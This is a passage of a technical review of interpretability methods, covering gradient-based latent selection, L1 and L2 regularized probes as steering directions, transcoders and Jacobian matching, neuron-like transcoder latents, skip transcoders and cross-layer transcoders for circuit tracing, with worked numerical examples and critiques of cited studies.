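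The choice of method also changed which latents looked important. In the example about the language spoken in Turkey, the latent whose ablation raised the probability of "Turkish" ranked only 23rd on a standard importance score. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability, even though that edit was four times as large. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their main results, but the broader comparison supports the same conclusion. For every model and task tested, sets of up to ten latents chosen by gradient had larger average ablation effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or probe coefficient.

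Choosing latents for ablation by their gradients takes little compute, since it needs only one backward pass per prompt. But the gradient measures the effect of small edits and can miss redundancy. In the earlier example with two latents and an output capped at 1, the total strength is 2, so a small change to either latent has no effect. The gradient is zero for both, even though ablating them together removes the entire output.

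## Regularized probes as intervention directions

An SAE latent needs interpreting after training, but a probe detects a property that the researcher chose in advance. Its weight vector w is therefore an obvious direction to try in steering and ablation. But w is trained to separate the labeled classes by the value of w · x, where x is the activation, and the best direction to add to x when steering can be quite different.

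### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they decode brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues give an example with two sensors in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). The first sensor picks up a signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal, so the best weights are (1, −1). The second sensor gets as much weight as the first, even though the signal never reaches it.

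Haufe and colleagues call the weights that extract a signal a filter. A pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each reading. In this example, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). For a single filter w, the pattern is proportional to

a = Σw

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the readings. Each entry of a is the covariance between one reading and the filter's output. The filter and the pattern point the same way if the readings are uncorrelated and vary equally, which is rarely true of activations. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, apply the distinction to SAEs, where the encoder vector acts as a filter and the decoder direction is the natural choice for steering.

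Haufe and colleagues also tested how closely filters resemble patterns by training logistic probes on 100 simulated datasets with 64 sensors and comparing the weights with the true pattern. The correlation was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with an L1 penalty and 0.76 with an L2 penalty. Multiplying the weights by the covariance raised it to at least 0.96 in every case. Haufe and colleagues warn that regularization does not make a filter interpretable. In this simulation, it brought the filter closer to the pattern, but much less than multiplying by the covariance did.

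### How an L2 penalty turns the direction

An L2 penalty adds a cost proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Its effect is easiest to see in linear discriminant analysis, a kind of probe with an exact formula. Let S be the covariance within each class and m the difference between the class means. With an L2 penalty of strength λ, the weights are

w = (S + λI)⁻¹m

where I is the identity matrix. Without the penalty, S⁻¹ turns w away from directions in which the activations are noisy. As λ grows, λI outweighs S and w turns toward m. Many researchers steer with m itself, which requires no probe.

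Suppose an activation has two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Within each class, both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The classes differ by 1 in x₁ and not at all in x₂, so m = (1, 0), and w points along (1, −0.9/(1 + λ)). The table shows what happens when a researcher steers by adding a vector of length 1 along w. The accuracies assume normally distributed activations and equally common classes.

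| λ | Direction of w | Probe accuracy | Change in x₂ | Effect if the output is x₁ | Effect if the output is x₁ − 0.9x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.9) | 87% | −0.67 | 0.74 | 1.35 |
| 1 | (1, −0.45) | 79% | −0.41 | 0.91 | 1.28 |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 69% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The unregularized probe is the most accurate because it uses x₂ to cancel the noise in x₁. Steering along it also lowers x₂, which is unrelated to the property. If later layers use x₂ for something else, lowering it causes a side effect. The edit also pushes x₁ and x₂ apart, though they normally rise and fall together, so it can easily produce an activation unlike those the model normally has. With a very large λ, steering moves the activation along the average difference between the classes and doesn't change x₂.

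But the best steering direction also depends on the model. Later layers receive the same noise as the probe and may also have learned to subtract x₂. If so, the unregularized direction has the largest effect per unit length, as the last column shows.

The comparison is clearer with directional ablation. Removing the component along (1, −0.9) leaves a difference of (0.45, 0.50) between the class means, and a new probe could still classify 60% of examples correctly. Removing the component along (1, 0) eliminates the difference.

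A stronger penalty isn't always better, because the difference of means includes everything that differs between the labeled examples. Suppose the true statements in a dataset are also longer. Let x₁ represent truth and x₂ represent length, with variances of 1 and 10 and no correlation. If the class means differ by 1 in both, the unregularized direction is (1, 0.1). At λ = 10 it is (1, 0.55). With a very large λ it approaches (1, 1), and steering along it would add nearly as much length as truth.

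Converting a regularized filter into a pattern can also go wrong. Haufe and colleagues note that the converted pattern exactly equals the difference of means only when there is no penalty. In the example with m = (1, 0), a very large λ already gives the direction (1, 0). Multiplying this by the covariance of the whole dataset turns it into (1, 0.72), which would raise x₂ even though the class means don't differ in x₂. The conversion worked well in their simulation, where they tuned the penalties for accuracy, but someone who wants the difference of means can compute it directly.

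### How an L1 penalty picks one input

An L1 penalty adds a term to a probe's training loss proportional to the sum of the absolute values of its weights, and it sets many of the weights to zero. When several inputs carry much the same information, the probe tends to keep one and drop the others.

Take two numbers with variance 1 and correlation 0.9 again, but now suppose the class means differ by 1 in x₁ and by 0.95 in x₂. The unpenalized weights minimize ½w · Sw − w · m. Adding an L1 penalty of 0.6(|w₁| + |w₂|) gives the direction (1, 0), so the probe ignores x₂ completely. An L2 penalty with λ = 0.6 gives (1, 0.83). Directional ablation then leaves these differences between the class means:

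| Penalty | Direction | Left in x₁ | Left in x₂ | Share removed if the output is x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.95 | 51% |
| L2 | (1, 0.83) | −0.06 | 0.07 | 99% |

If the model's output depends only on x₂, ablating along the L1 direction has no effect, even though the model uses the property. If another sample of text had a slightly larger difference in x₂, the L1 penalty would keep x₂ and drop x₁, and the ablation would change the output.

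Haufe and colleagues also point out that a filter with only a few nonzero weights can extract a signal that is present in many readings, so sparse weights don't show that a property is confined to a few places. The same applies to a sparse probe trained on SAE latents. If several latents support the same word, as seems to happen in an early layer of Llama Scope, the probe may select only one, and ablating it will leave the others active.

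### Accuracy barely constrains the penalty

Researchers usually choose a probe's penalty by its accuracy on held-out examples, but in high-dimensional activations, very different directions can be almost equally accurate. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) trained logistic probes on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using factual statements that the model was instructed to answer deceptively. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% with no penalty and at three penalty strengths. Of the 30 SAE latents with the largest weights in the unregularized probe, 23 were also in the top 30 under a weak penalty, 18 under a medium one and only 4 under the strongest. Tiwari and colleagues therefore left these probes out of their main experiments.

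*Detection Without Correction* (2026) varied the L2 penalty on a hallucination probe over a 10,000-fold range. The probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, changed by at most 0.8%. The paper takes this as evidence of a robust direction, but results from Tiwari and colleagues suggest the direction could have changed substantially. Steering along the probe's direction did not correct the model's errors, though the test covered only one token position and one layer.

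The choice between a probe and the difference of means matters less when the two directions nearly coincide. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared them for compassion and honesty in a Llama and a Qwen model. Their average cosine similarity was 0.98 or 0.99 for compassion and 0.94 for honesty in Llama, but only 0.80 for honesty in Qwen, where the classes overlapped more. The paper suggests that logistic regression may be preferable in such cases because it optimizes discrimination, which is a reason to prefer it for detection but not necessarily for steering.

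The penalty can also change the dose. *RAPTOR* (2026) tunes the L2 penalty of a logistic probe and then steers until the probe's own output reaches a target, such as a probability of 0.9999. If the steering direction has length 1 and points along w, moving the probability from 0.5 to 0.9999 requires a strength of

α = 9.2/‖w‖

A penalty that halves the length of w doubles the size of the edit, even if the direction stays the same. The paper measures success partly by how often the probe reaches its target. A large enough edit along w always makes the probe reach its target, whether or not the model's behavior changes.

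Few studies vary a probe's penalty and then intervene with the resulting directions. *Pretty Linear Liars* (November 2026) does this most directly, using ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty. A stronger penalty made interventions more faithful but the property harder to decode. The two-number example has the same trade-off when the output depends on x₁ alone.

Choosing λ to maximize the variance of the activations along the probe's direction, which the paper also considers, doesn't work because this variance always rises with λ, so the penalty ends up too strong. In the two-number example, the variance along w is 0.10 without a penalty, 0.33 at λ = 1 and close to 1 when λ is very large. The researcher therefore has to choose λ by testing interventions. The paper's theory covers regression on continuous targets, while most probes are logistic classifiers, and it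 suggests a similar study of logistic probes as a next step. By its own account, *RAPTOR* chooses the penalty by validation accuracy, without looking at the effect of interventions.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (November 2026) measures how well a family of directions works for probing and for steering. The family runs from the unregularized discriminant filter to the difference of means, the same two endpoints that the L2 penalty connects. The paper compares steering at equal KL divergence on neutral sentences, which doesn't guarantee equal disruption of the task itself.

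### When a readable property has little effect

A probe can detect a property accurately even if most of what it detects has no influence on the output. Tiwari and colleagues tested this with a truth direction that has no penalty to tune. They ranked SAE latents by how closely their decoder directions aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each latent. Only about 12% of the top latents appeared on both lists. They then ablated sets of 16 latents and measured how often the answer changed and how far the probe's output moved:

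| Latents ablated | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Chosen by alignment and activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Ablating the latents most aligned with the probe changed the probe's output three times as much as ablating those high on both lists, but changed half as many answers. It also removed more of the activation's length (13.9% versus 5.7%), so the size of the edit doesn't explain why fewer answers changed.

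Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction has a causal role, although the paper's title could suggest otherwise. Alignment failed to identify which latents carry that effect. It ignores how active a latent is, which determines how much an ablation subtracts. The set chosen by both alignment and activation changed the most answers and moved the probe the most.

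The ablations did not make the model more honest either. In one test that ablated latents ranked high on both lists, 86 answers switched from "True" to "False" and 4 switched the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

A probe's weights can also give the wrong sign for the effect of steering. For 361 pairs of a latent direction and a task, Guo and colleagues compared a probe given only the activation's component along that direction with a probe also given other measurements. In 108 pairs, the two probes implied opposite signs for the effect of the same intervention. The measured effect of steering was typically a few percent of the probe's coefficient.

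In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) report a large gap in medical triage between how well a probe detected hazards and how well steering corrected the model's misses. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient cases, of which 144 contained a hazard. The model flagged only 65 of these (45%), but an L2-regularized logistic probe separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Steering at the highest strength corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards and disrupted 4 of the 65 correct detections.

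This result is weaker evidence about probes than it seems, because Basu and colleagues steered along the difference of means between hazards the model had caught and hazards it had missed, not along the probe's weights. This vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the direction separating hazardous from benign cases.

The gap is also probably smaller than reported. The original scoring matched phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice written in the third person. A refined version raised the model's detection rate from 45% to 73%. The probe may also have had an easier task, because physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 benign ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only the source of the text would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

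Basu and colleagues also set 20 hazard-related SAE latents to their average activations on correctly detected hazards, and no answer changed. They suggest that later layers compensated. But they trained the SAE on only 62,662 tokens, and about 1,455 of its 16,384 latents were active on each token. The SAE may not have learned useful directions, so this result is weak evidence about SAE steering in general.

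Some null results leave it unclear whether the steering was strong enough to have an effect. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) steered along a logistic probe for errors that spread through a model's written reasoning, at strengths from −10 to 10. Neither the probe's direction nor random directions had a meaningful effect. The paper concludes that the probe can detect the signal but can't be used to control it. However, an edit that was too small would give the same result, and in one set of examples the error rate was already 0%, so steering could not lower it.

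### SAE latents and supervised directions

If reading and writing favor different directions, a method's detection score should be a poor guide to its steering score. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, measured both for many concepts in Gemma 2 models. The steering score combines the concept, instruction and fluency ratings that Wang and colleagues later used:

| Direction | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
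|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The difference of means and the probe detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means steered more than twice as well. This would be expected if the probe's weights were partly canceling noise, though the benchmark didn't test that explanation. SAE latents were much worse than the probe at detection but better at steering. When Wu and colleagues used labeled examples to choose a better latent for each concept, detection improved but steering didn't. Prompting the model to include the concept worked much better than SAEs.

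Jørgensen and Hansen replied in May 2026 that SAEs can do much better. They mainly changed how latents were chosen. Wu and colleagues had relied on public descriptions of latents written by language models. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They measured how well each latent's activity predicted each tag and dropped latents that scored poorly on a test of their effect on the output. They kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs from each site.

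With these latents, SAE steering of Gemma-2-9B came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights, but still scored below prompting. The selected latents also steered better than random ones when both kept their original descriptions, so the choice of latents mattered apart from the new labels. Leaving out the test of effects on the output made only a modest difference, so in this case a latent's activity was a useful guide to its causal effect. SAEs with low and high L0 gave similar results.

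The steering strength is less likely to explain the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 values for each latent, from 100 to 575, and set the latent to the chosen value on every token. They say that AxBench used one strength for all latents, but AxBench describes choosing a factor for each concept, so both studies tuned the strength individually. Jørgensen and Hansen's search may still have been more reliable, because they generated responses to 20 instructions at every strength and used repeated cross-validation.

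The overall metric was the same as in AxBench, but the concepts were different. Prompting also scored higher on the new tags, perhaps because short tags are easier to understand than the old descriptions. On the concept rating alone, the gap between SAE steering and prompting mostly closed. Keeping the 50 best pairs also selects topics that the SAE represents well, while AxBench required a direction for every concept.

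The reply's full title says that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", but the evidence is indirect. Jørgensen and Hansen reran prompting and the original SAE method, and took the other baseline scores from AxBench, which used different concepts. The difference of means might also have scored higher on the new tags. A fair comparison would compute the difference of means from the same Stack Exchange posts, train probes on them at several penalty strengths, and search over doses in the same way for every direction.

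## Replacing one layer with a transcoder

SAEs and probes describe activations that the model has already computed. Researchers use transcoders to describe how an MLP computes its output. The training loss is an SAE's with a different target, the MLP's output y, while the activations zᵢ still come from the MLP's input x:

‖y − b − Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

Many recent transcoders use TopK or JumpReLU instead of the L1 penalty.

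Dunefsky and colleagues wanted the connections between latents to hold on every input. With one SAE before an MLP and another after it, a latent for Polish surnames may activate a later latent in one sentence but not in another, because the MLP between them is nonlinear. With transcoders, the weight connecting two latents is the same for every input.

Researchers can still edit the original model much as they do with an SAE. They compute how the edit changes the latents' contributions and add only that change to the real MLP's output, as *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) describes.

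Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that the switch from SAEs to transcoders raised the standard a tool has to meet. An SAE's directions can validly describe an activation however the model produced it. But a transcoder can give the right outputs by the wrong mechanism, just as two different sorting algorithms can return the same list. The transcoder and the model may then behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. A transcoder can't diverge very far from the model's mechanism, because it replaces a single layer and has only one nonlinearity of its own, but Olah's example shows that some divergence is possible.

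### A latent that memorizes one input

The layer in this example computes the absolute value of each number in x:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Most numbers in the training inputs are zero, and the rest are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The correct transcoder has two latents per number, one for positive values and one for negative values. When Olah used a tanh penalty instead of L1, the transcoder learned almost exactly this solution.

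Olah then replaced 5% of the inputs with a single repeated point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned an extra latent that detects p and outputs p, and the latents for the first three numbers stopped activating on p. The layer has no special mechanism for p, so the extra latent comes entirely from the transcoder's training.

For example, the extra latent could have the activation ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and add that amount to each of the first three outputs. The table compares the two solutions near p:

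| | Three separate latents | One memorizing latent |
|---|---|---|
| Output at p | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Active latents | 3 | 1 |
| Sum of activations, with decoder directions of length 1 | 3 | 1.73 |
| Output if x₁ falls to 0.9 | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |

Both solutions are exact at p, but the memorizing latent is sparser. Sparsity is also why SAEs learn absorption. The bottom row shows that the mechanism is wrong, because in the real layer x₁ affects only the first output.

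This would mislead someone running an ablation. On p, ablating the latent for positive x₁ has no effect, although the layer uses x₁. Ablating the memorizing latent removes all three outputs, as if the layer handled them as a unit.

The transcoder memorizes a point that the layer has not memorized only if the transcoder's training data repeats the point and its training favors sparse activations. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, memorization depended on their product. Web text is full of repeated license notices and other boilerplate, so both conditions probably hold for language models too. But a language model may have memorized the same text, in which case a latent that memorizes it would be correct.

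### Matching the layer's Jacobian

The Jacobian of a layer is a matrix that records how much each output changes per small change in each input. At p, the real layer's Jacobian for the first three numbers has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The memorizing latent's Jacobian is all ones. Olah therefore suggests adding the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss:

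‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

In the example this equals 6, because six entries are 1 instead of 0. Computing full Jacobians for a language model would take a lot of compute, but averaging ‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖² over suitable random vectors v gives the same quantity, up to a constant factor. Each term compares how the layer and the transcoder respond to a small change to the input in the direction v. In the absolute-value model, adding this loss removed the memorizing latent, but the latents for the three repeated numbers stayed slightly rotated.

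A transcoder can satisfy the new loss without learning the right mechanism. For example, a latent with the activation ReLU(10x₁ − 9.99) has a slope of 10 at x₁ = 1 but an activation of only 0.01. Latents like this can correct the Jacobian while adding almost nothing to the output or to an L1 penalty. Olah found that the tanh penalty helped considerably, and suggested also penalizing the size of each latent's contribution to the Jacobian.

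A perfect match may not be desirable. If a layer spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian will include small responses belonging to those other features, and a transcoder that reproduced them would be copying interference. Olah describes the note as very preliminary and tests the remedy only on the toy model.

Transcoders for real models also match the MLP's Jacobian poorly. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared the Jacobians of the MLPs in an 18-layer language model with those of their transcoders, and found that the match got worse as the transcoders grew. Part of the mismatch is unavoidable because each active latent responds to only one input direction. A transcoder with 50 active latents can therefore respond to at most 50 independent directions, while the MLP may respond to thousands.

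### A language model with known units

In most language models, nobody knows which latents a transcoder should find. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) avoids this problem by training a small language model on children's stories with a TopK rule inside its MLPs. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons and keeps only the 8 most active on each token, so its output is a sum of 8 known vectors. A transcoder of the same width could reproduce that output exactly.

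They trained transcoders and SAEs with 8,192 latents on one of these layers. For each neuron, they found the latent with the most similar direction and averaged the cosines:

| Sparsity rule | Transcoder, encoder | Transcoder, decoder | SAE, decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 4 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| TopK, k = 8 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| TopK, k = 16 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| BatchTopK, k = 8 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
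| Matryoshka, k = 8 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.37 |

Random directions would score roughly 0.24. The transcoders did clearly better than the SAEs under every rule, which supports the idea that predicting the output from the input constrains the solution more. Matryoshka training moved the latents furthest from the real neurons. Doubling k made little difference.

But even the TopK transcoder with the correct k was far from recovering the neurons completely. Its relative squared error was only about 1%, yet its decoder directions had an average cosine of 0.71 with the neurons' output vectors. A few neurons were almost never active, which lowers the average somewhat. In an ordinary language model, a 1% error would look excellent, and nobody could check the directions against the true ones.

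### Latents that match single neurons

Some transcoder latents are close copies of ordinary MLP neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for such latents in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

These models use gated MLPs, in which neuron i has two input vectors. If gᵢ and uᵢ are the dot products of x with these vectors, the neuron's activation is

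aᵢ = σ(gᵢ)uᵢ

where σ is a smooth version of ReLU. When the neuron is strongly active, gᵢ is usually large and positive, so aᵢ is close to gᵢuᵢ. If gᵢ and uᵢ are also similar in size, the neuron responds mainly to the sum of its two input vectors when uᵢ is positive, and to their difference when uᵢ is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign. They call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder vector and its decoder direction both have a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. In a space of 2,560 dimensions, the closest of 20,000 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.08, so these matches aren't coincidences.

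Neuron-like latents are a minority of each dictionary, but they are active more than ten times as often as other latents on average. With a threshold of 0.7, they made up these shares:

| Transcoder | Share of dictionary, later half of layers | Share of activations, earlier half | Share of activations, later half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, lower L0 | 7% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18% | 22% | 55% |
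| Qwen3-1.7B | 4% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 9% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32,000 latents | 31% | 24% | 34% |

According to the paper's summary figure, these latents account for over 50% of activations in late layers. By this measure, the share exceeded 50% in 7 of the 13 transcoders. The shares are higher with a threshold of 0.6 and at a layer two thirds of the way through each model.

A latent whose decoder direction matches a neuron may still be active on different inputs from that neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski sampled such latents and tested how well the neuron's activation predicted when the latent was active. The median AUROC was 0.977, but 29% of the pairs scored below 0.7, mostly those whose encoder vectors didn't match. Even well-matched latents tend to be active only about a third as often as their neurons.

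Neuron-like latents also account for most of the agreement with the layer's Jacobian. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. Keeping only the neuron-like latents gave about the same cosine, and keeping only the others gave about 0.05. In late layers, the most active neurons had a cosine with the MLP 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders did. This test covers only small changes to the input, so the other latents could still describe how the layer responds to larger changes.

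### Which latents recur across seeds

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random seed. They counted a latent as stable if the other transcoder had one with similar encoder and decoder directions, using a threshold of 0.7 for both. These are the results for transcoders with about 262,000 latents at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B:

| Training | Latents in use | Stable latents | Neuron-like latents |
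|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 64 | 259,000 | 21,000 | 14,000 |
| TopK, k = 64, different code and initialization | 83,000 | 28,000 | 14,000 |
| JumpReLU, L0 of about 30 | 202,000 | 67,000 | 13,000 |

In the first TopK transcoder, most stable latents were neuron-like. The paper concludes that only neuron-like latents recur across seeds. The JumpReLU result contradicts this, because even if all 13,000 of that transcoder's neuron-like latents were stable, they would make up only about a fifth of its stable latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski report the JumpReLU result in an appendix and do not explain it.

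Some of the instability in the TopK transcoder comes from incomplete training. Its neuron-like latents had turned almost perpendicular to their random starting directions, but the others still had a median cosine of 0.48 with theirs. Two seeds start from different directions, so latents that hardly move will differ between seeds. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most of the latents in use had moved far from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron.

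Initialization can also make latents match neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoder vectors near neuron directions, the share of latents whose encoder had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%. In a transcoder initialized this way, a match is weak evidence that the latent learned the neuron's direction during training.

Stability across seeds also doesn't prove that a latent reflects the layer's mechanism. The memorizing latent in the absolute-value model would probably recur with every seed, because every training run would include the same repeated point and reward memorizing it.

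### Prediction against reconstruction

If so many latents resemble neurons, researchers might do just as well with the neurons themselves. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by keeping only the k most active neurons in each MLP and setting the rest to zero. Without any correction, this worked badly. On Gemma 3 4B, the FVU was above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average output. They then trained a linear map W and an offset c to correct the pruned output y_k:

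ŷ = W y_k + c

Across several models, the corrected neurons had a lower KL divergence from the original model's predictions than the transcoders did, but a higher FVU. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that much of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behavior.

The comparison is uneven because the neurons' correction was trained on both FVU and KL divergence, using about 160 million tokens, whereas transcoders are usually trained on squared error alone. This difference could matter a lot, since Karvonen repaired much of the damage SAEs do to predictions by fine-tuning them with a similar mixed loss on far less text. A fairer test would attach the same kind of linear map to each transcoder's output and train it with the same loss on the same text. If the neurons still had a lower KL divergence at the same L0, the advantage would come from the neurons rather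 than the correction.

One part of the experiment avoids this problem. Adding a linear path from the MLP's input to the corrected neurons lowered FVU but not KL divergence, even though both versions had the same training loss. As with SAEs, better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better predictions. It is unclear how this version compares with transcoders on FVU, because according to the main text the extra terms close some of the gap, but an appendix reports a higher FVU for the transcoders than for the neurons with the linear path.

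A tool trained on predictions can learn shortcuts that preserve the output. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a model's weights into simple parts instead of training a substitute layer. They report that their method holds up better than end-to-end training when test conditions differ from training conditions, as they do during an intervention. The correction W also changes the effect of an ablation. Removing neuron i from the original MLP subtracts aᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the neuron's output vector, but removing it from the corrected model subtracts aᵢWdᵢ.

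Transcoders have a clearer advantage for very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for latents and neurons that detect 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "social security". On Gemma 3 4B, the example that most activated the best transcoder latent contained the phrase 76% of the time, compared with 0% for the best neuron. The training method also mattered, since on Qwen3-4B a Matryoshka transcoder reached 22% and an ordinary TopK one only 3%. But on 113 broader classification tasks, single neurons did better on average than single latents in every model tested. Neurons were also about as easy to interpret as latents at their highest activations, but harder across their whole activation range.

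### Edits to latents that match nothing stable

Suppose a transcoder latent matches no neuron, disappears when the seed changes, and contributes little to the Jacobian. Steering with it still adds a known vector d to the MLP's output. If the model's behavior changes, the original model's later layers are sensitive to d, regardless of where d came from. Ablating the latent likewise shows the effect of subtracting d, scaled by the latent's activation, on the tokens where the latent is active. Neither result shows that the layer detects the latent's supposed concept or produces d in a single step.

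A researcher can test whether the latent describes the layer correctly by changing the MLP's input and comparing the real output with the transcoder's prediction. In the absolute-value model, lowering x₁ alone immediately shows that the latent is memorizing, while ablating the latent at p does not.

Shabalin and Piotrowski give an example of how hard ablations are to interpret here. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. They found 87 transcoder latents that write to the same output directions, of which 63 closely matched one of the neurons and 24 matched less well. Subtracting the latents' contributions had these effects on addition:

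| Latents ablated | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 63 close matches | 75.2% |
| The 24 weaker matches | No noticeable change |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

They conclude that the 24 weaker matches are artifacts of incomplete training. But if the 24 were irrelevant, ablating all 87 latents should have left accuracy near 75%. The 24 may carry a redundant copy of the same information, or they may just make the edit larger. Subtracting twice the contribution of the 63 close matches lowered accuracy to 43.7%, so size alone could explain much of the extra drop. A control that removed an equal amount along the same directions using only the 63 would help separate these explanations.

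A latent that matches no single neuron may also correspond to a combination of several. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, but none is specific to that color. One also responds to "transparent", another to color words in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted". A TopK transcoder had two latents whose strongest activations were all on "red". A weighted sum of four neurons approximated each latent's decoder direction (cosines of 0.85 and 0.78). Researchers can test such a latent by editing the four neurons and checking whether the effect is similar to that of editing the latent.

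### Skip transcoders

Much of what an MLP does may be close to linear, and an ordinary transcoder has to spend latents on reproducing that part. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, add a linear path that bypasses the latents:

ŷ = b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ + W_skip x

This path can respond to every input direction at once, so the number of active latents no longer limits the Jacobian's rank. On Pythia-160M with k = 32, replacing an MLP with an ordinary transcoder raised the language model's loss by 1.23%, compared with 0.73% for a skip transcoder and 1.10% for an SAE on the MLP's output. An LLM rated the two transcoders' latents about equally interpretable, and both as more interpretable than the SAE's.

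The skip path also changes what an ablation removes. Suppose an MLP's output along some direction is 3x when x is positive and x when x is negative. These three transcoders all reproduce it exactly:

| Skip path | Latents | Removed by ablating the active latent at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 ReLU(x) and −ReLU(−x) | 3 |
| x | 2 ReLU(x) | 2 |
| 3x | 2 ReLU(−x) | 0, because no latent is active |

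If x is usually positive, the last version is the sparsest, so a sparsity penalty would favor it. A researcher would then find no latent to ablate on most inputs, even though the MLP's output on those inputs depends strongly on x. A skip transcoder's latents describe departures from a linear map, so researchers need to examine the map as well. Paulo and colleagues left interpreting W_skip to future work. They also did not test their latents on the available unlearning and concept-erasure benchmarks, which they could not adapt to transcoders.

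The linear path doesn't remove neuron-like latents either. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that these latents accounted for 55% of activations in one skip transcoder two thirds of the way through Llama-3.2-1B.

Other designs make the latents more expressive. Lindsey and colleagues replace each latent's fixed output direction with a small linear map that is active only on some inputs. At the same L0, this matched the MLP's Jacobian much better than a transcoder did. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) uses a related design and reports better accuracy than ordinary and skip transcoders at a given sparsity. But when a unit's output direction varies with the input, researchers have no single vector to steer with.

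## Tracing circuits across layers

A transcoder describes how one layer computes its output, but many behaviors depend on several layers in sequence. To complete "calc: 36+59=", for example, a model has to read two numbers, add their final digits, estimate the size of the sum and combine the results. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced a widely used procedure for drawing such a computation as a graph. A sparsity penalty, two pruning thresholds and an error term affect what the graph shows.

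### From transcoders to a replacement model

The procedure starts with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each latent in a CLT reads the residual stream at its own layer, as in an ordinary transcoder, but has a separate decoder direction for its own layer and every later one. If dᵢ(ℓ) is the direction that latent i adds at layer ℓ, the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output is

ŷ(ℓ) = Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ(ℓ)

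where the sum covers all latents in layer ℓ and earlier layers. Training minimizes the squared error over all layers plus the penalty

λ Σᵢ tanh(c‖Dᵢ‖zᵢ)

where Dᵢ is one long vector made by joining all of latent i's decoder directions.

This design is useful because models often strengthen the same feature in several successive layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen latents in a row, while the CLT had Copenhagen latents only in layer 1. The average path from input to output was 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the CLT.

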